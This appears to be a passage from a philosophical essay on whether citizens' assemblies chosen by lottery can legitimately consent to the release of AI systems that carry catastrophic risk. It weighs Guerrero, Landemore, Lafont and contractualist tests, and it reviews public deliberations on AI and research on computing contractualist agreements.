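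To consent on behalf of other people, someone needs authority from them. A patient can appoint her sister to make medical decisions for her if she falls unconscious, and the sister's agreement then counts because the patient gave her that power. Being chosen by lottery does not give a person that power. If a hospital drew one patient's name from a hat and asked him to approve an operation on everyone in the ward, his approval would not count as the other patients' consent, even if the draw was fair.

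Panel members don't always see themselves as representatives either. The legal scholar Ethan Leib, writing in Mansbridge's symposium, cites figures showing that about 35% of the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on the climate said they spoke only for themselves, and just 22 claimed to speak for the public.

### The case for choosing people by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would give such panels far more power than they have now. His 2024 book *Lottocracy* proposes replacing elected legislatures with 20 bodies, each with 450 people and responsible for one area of policy. According to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, members would serve for three years, choose which proposals to consider, hear from experts and people affected, discuss what they had learned, and vote.

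Guerrero's main argument is that most voters know too little to tell whether politicians are solving problems, which leaves politicians free to serve the rich and powerful. People chosen by lot have no donors to please and have time to learn. That is attractive for a panel on AI, where companies have a great deal of money at stake. But an objection in Boston Review is that powerful interests could influence the experts or the agenda instead. This worry is especially serious for AI, because many of the people who know most about the most capable systems work for the companies that built them.

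Guerrero also thinks that a fair chance of serving is a meaningful way to take part in politics. According to another review of his book (Greene 2026, *Lottocracy*), he puts a citizen's lifetime chance at roughly 12%. That figure must depend mostly on bodies other than the 20 national ones, whose 3,000 new members a year would include fewer than one American in a thousand over 60 years. A single global panel of 100 would give each person a chance of about one in 80 million.

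Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends large assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020), alongside petitions, online participation and referendums. She expects a random sample to reflect the public's views and knowledge better than an elected parliament does. Achen replies that these samples are not really random, because about 80% of those invited in Iceland refused, as did more than 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In several assemblies, the share of well-educated people was more than twice that in the population. Landemore answers that quotas, pay and childcare reduce the bias, and that parliaments are much less representative. She may well be right about parliaments, but a panel that is more representative than a parliament can still leave out the person with the strongest complaint.

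Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren made a more modest proposal in 2012. Nobody has time to study every public question, so citizens could follow a panel's recommendation on those they had not studied, for example in a referendum. Warren and John Gastil developed the idea in *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* (2015), where they call such panels "trusted information proxies". Each citizen would still cast her own vote, so the panel would advise her rather than consent for her.

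### Who gives the panel its authority

Guerrero gives an example in which a few unhurt passengers have to make decisions for a larger group of survivors stranded by a plane crash. Nobody gave them this power, but like the flight attendant in Estlund's example, they seem entitled to take charge because somebody has to.

The example does not transfer well to AI. The unhurt passengers are responding to a danger they did not create, and the injured may be unable to decide. It would be different if the unhurt passengers let a company test a risky drug on injured people who were able to answer. An AI developer needs this second kind of authority, because it wants permission to expose people to a new danger.

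In her reply to critics, Landemore accepts that her system would be legitimate only if the whole people sometimes authorised it in referendums. Daniela Cammack, who studies ancient Greek democracy, explains in the same symposium why a lottery cannot provide this authorisation by itself. If everyone who wanted to take part in a decision could have done so, we can infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide. We cannot infer this when a lottery is used, because most people who wanted to take part had no opportunity. Pénigaud de Mourgues, in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, is more sympathetic to lotteries than many of their critics, but agrees that an assembly chosen by lot could get its political authority only from citizens' consent.

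A country could hold a referendum on whether to let a panel decide. That would give the panel a much stronger claim to authority, but the outvoted would still not have consented, and the panel would have no authority over foreigners. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, note that AI has a global reach while most governing bodies have authority only within their own territory. A panel commissioned by a company would have an even weaker claim, because nobody outside the company has authorised it.

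### Blind deference

Lafont's objection applies even if citizens authorise a panel. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont defines blind deference as letting others decide when one has no reason to expect them to decide as one would oneself after thinking it over with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. Someone who knows little about an issue and cannot follow the technical details can still avoid blind deference by following the advice of a group that shares her values.

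Suppose a citizen knows only that the panel voted 65 to 35. The 35 heard the same evidence and took part in the same discussions as the majority, and she might have voted with them. Lafont argues that the two main reasons for letting a panel decide undermine each other. One is that its members are like everyone else, but they become less so as they learn and change their minds. The other is that they are better informed, but in that case a group of experts might be a better choice still.

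One reply is that a citizen who has no idea how her values differ from other people's should think it about 65% likely that she would have voted with the majority. Lafont's claim that citizens have no more reason to think a panel's majority shares their values than that its minority does therefore seems too strong. She herself accepts a similar point from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that under certain conditions majority rule gives each person her way more often than any other rule, and that someone who defers to the majority for that reason does not do so blindly.

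This reply gives many people a good reason to follow a panel's advice, but not Jeb, the Amish farmer, who knows that his values are unusual. The panel's agreement also does not amount to consent from everyone else. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on a patient just because 65% of similar patients would agree.

Mansbridge replies that deference is not blind if citizens authorise a panel and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that people who freely hand all decisions to a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can remove him later. The comparison is harsh, because a panel decides one question and then disbands. But the right to withdraw authority is of little use when the panel's decision may kill everyone before anyone can exercise that right.

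Pénigaud de Mourgues doubts that a panel's resemblance to the public conflicts with its members' learning. People expect elected representatives both to reflect the public's views and to improve on them, so it is unclear why a panel could not do both. He adds that members chosen by lot would probably have to explain themselves to win the public's consent. This is a good defense of a panel that gives its reasons, but a weaker defense of one that only announces a vote.

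Lafont does not want to abolish panels. She thinks a minority could use one to challenge public opinion, by showing that a random sample adopted the minority's view after hearing the evidence. In her view, the result should restart the public debate rather than settle it. She also worries that deference could make support look stronger than it is, for example by turning a 65% vote in a referendum into 80%. For that to happen, about 43% of voters would have to follow the panel without forming a view of their own.

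### Counting votes and comparing complaints

A panel usually decides by vote, while the contractualist test depends on the strongest complaint. If Ann sat on a panel with 99 people who had headaches, and everyone voted in their own interest, the panel would cure the headaches and let her die.

The same can happen in the earlier gamble, where a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life. If the launch has a 30% risk of killing everyone, people who cared only about their own expected years would vote as follows.

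| Years left without a launch | Expected change if the system is launched | Complaint against launching | Complaint against never launching | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −10 | 24 | 14 | No |
| 60 | −4 | 18 | 14 | No |
| 40 | +2 | 12 | 14 | Yes |
| 20 | +8 | 6 | 14 | Yes |

Anyone with fewer than about 47 years left to live would vote to launch, and that probably includes most adults. Frick's rule forbids the launch because of the newborn in the first row, but a newborn can't sit on the panel. When the prize is very large, someone close to death has the strongest complaint, and that person may be too ill to attend for several weekends.

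Organisers could ask panel members to judge whose complaint is strongest instead of voting for their own interests. Leib thinks assemblies should learn from juries, whose members have a defined role and swear an oath to perform it. He also suspects ordinary people do better with a narrow question than with open-ended policymaking. Both suggestions would bring a panel closer to the contractualist test. But a majority can still underestimate a loss that none of its members would suffer, and even members who vote unanimously may disagree about the odds.

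### Who is missing from the room

Some complaints will go unheard because nobody who has them is on the panel. If each of 100 members is an independent random draw, a group that forms 1% of the population has no member with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Members on the panel | Chance that a group forming 1% of the population is absent | Chance that a group forming 0.1% is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
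| 150 | 22% | 86% |
| 450 | 1% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A group that makes up 1% of the world's population has about 80 million people. If there were 20 such groups, a global panel of 100 would leave out about seven of them on average. If members of one such group accepted invitations half as often as everyone else, the chance that the panel included none of them would rise from 37% to about 60%.

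Organisers can reserve places for small groups. One member from each group may be enough to collect evidence about complaints, because a complaint does not become stronger when more people share it. But if every small group gets a place, the panel no longer resembles the population, and its vote becomes a worse forecast unless the organisers adjust for this when they count the votes. It is better to decide beforehand what the panel is for.

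Reserved places also work only for groups that the organisers have thought of. A census can identify people by age or religion, but not those who would find a life of 1,400 years unbearable. Organisers could invite the public to submit objections before the panel meets and then, for each serious objection, offer a place to someone who holds it.

Newborns and people too ill to attend need advocates. An advocate can describe a newborn's prospects and press the newborn's complaint, much as a court-appointed guardian speaks for a child. It would help if some advocates were assigned to oppose whatever the majority favoured. Greene makes a related criticism of Guerrero, drawing on John Stuart Mill's view that an assembly needs a base for organised opposition to avoid groupthink. A panel whose members all want to be reasonable and agreeable may lack such a base. However, an advocate can supply only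 evidence, because she has no more authority than the panel to consent for a newborn.

Requiring a supermajority is of limited use. If the panel needed 67 votes to approve the system, the release in the opening example would fail, but a group with only one member on the panel could not block anything, however strong its complaint. Like a veto, a supermajority rule also favours the existing situation, and requiring unanimity would bring back the veto. Even under unanimity, if 1% of people would always refuse and everyone else would agree, a panel of 100 chosen by lottery would approve the system 37% of the time, when the lottery happened to pick none of the refusers.

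Written reasons seem the most promising remedy. The panel could be required to state the strongest complaint against releasing the system and the strongest complaint against each alternative, say who has them, and explain why one outweighs the others. A reader could then see whether the panel had understood her complaint, instead of guessing from the vote whether she would have agreed. Ballangé (2024) argues that people should trust a panel's recommendations only if its deliberations have been open to the public throughout and its members can reasonably justify the outcome to those who did not take part. Ballangé later questioned whether panels can restore lost trust, arguing in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis* (2025) that they depend on people already having confidence in the system that authorises them. Good reasons may therefore persuade few people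 if the panel reports to a company they distrust.

### What panels on AI have discussed

Members of the public have already deliberated about AI, though mostly about questions more ordinary than catastrophic risk. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to seem human and to use past conversations, as long as users knew about it.

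In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles, which overlapped by about half with the ones it had written itself. Participants voted online without discussing the rules, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to a deliberating panel.

Smaller groups have considered how to govern AI. Around the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British organisation Connected by Data convened 11 members of the public. Their recommendations included a global body for governing AI that would have citizens on it. In 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI and agreed on nine messages for policymakers.

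None of these four groups had the task of setting a tolerable probability of catastrophe. Developers have set their limits in other ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one developer drew on research and on information shared in industry forums to decide which capabilities would be unacceptably dangerous.

*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) asks what level of existential risk, if any, society should accept in pursuing advanced AI, and suggests Deliberative Polls for discussing such questions. It also warns of "existential fatigue", in which people overloaded with information stop paying attention to remote dangers. Paying panel members to concentrate can help with this, but the problem returns when the panel tries to explain its conclusions to everyone else.

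It is also unclear how a panel should turn its members' answers into one number. Suppose each member writes down the highest risk of extinction they would accept for a stated benefit. Setting the limit at the median answer could expose half the members to a risk they consider too high, while setting it at the lowest would give the most cautious member a veto. A contractualist would have to examine the reasons behind the answers, and treat someone who has a lot to lose differently from someone who misunderstood the question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as an unsolved question which decision-making approaches can handle such trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure.

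### Computing an agreement

Some researchers hope that AI can work out what people would agree to without assembling them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach in an ideal negotiation. "Resource-rational" means that a system should put more effort into the approximation when the added accuracy justifies it. In a familiar, low-stakes case, it might follow a rule. In an unusual one, it might simulate a negotiation between the people affected. Levine and colleagues class citizens' assemblies as actual bargaining, which is slower and more expensive than either method.

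One way they measure a good agreement is to multiply what each person gains compared with having no agreement. If one option gives Alice 9 and Belinda 1, the product is 9. If another gives them 4 each, the product is 16, so it scores higher even though its total is smaller.

Unlike Frick's rule, this approach in effect gives Jeb a veto. A risky AI system would leave him worse off in expectation, so an agreement that everyone would join for their own benefit cannot include him. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that one could aim instead for what nobody could reasonably reject, but they use mutual benefit in their paper.

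Levine and colleagues tested several language models on 240 cases involving AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one hard case, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who cannot be reached. Models that followed rules did badly on the hard cases, while models that simulated a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers on both kinds but wrote much longer responses. However, the researchers themselves decided which answers were correct. The experiment shows that models can apply this kind of reasoning when told to, but not that the people in the cases would accept the results.

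*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) stays closer to Scanlon. In its example, a household robot knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell that person's partner. The robot keeps the secret because the smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2. It compares reasons one at a time and never adds them up, so the result would be the same if 100 relatives each had a reason of weight 2 to be told.

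The result would change if the partner's weight were 4. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from the context. They also warn that people could manipulate the outcome by misstating their preferences. A company that chose the weights for its own product would again be judging its own case, and the numbers would make that harder to see. The method also treats the facts as settled and considers one action at a time, so it cannot resolve a dispute about the odds of catastrophe or track risks that build up over many releases.

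These methods could still help a panel. A program could apply Frick's rule to thousands of combinations of age, income, attitude to risk and estimated danger, and show which ones change the verdict. This might reveal a complaint that nobody on the panel had considered. Before using a simulated panel to predict what real panels would decide, researchers would need to compare their answers on similar questions. Even a close match would not show that anyone had consented. Levine and colleagues think actual bargaining matters most in new situations that involve many parties and call for a definite agreement, and releasing a system that might kill everyone is such a situation.
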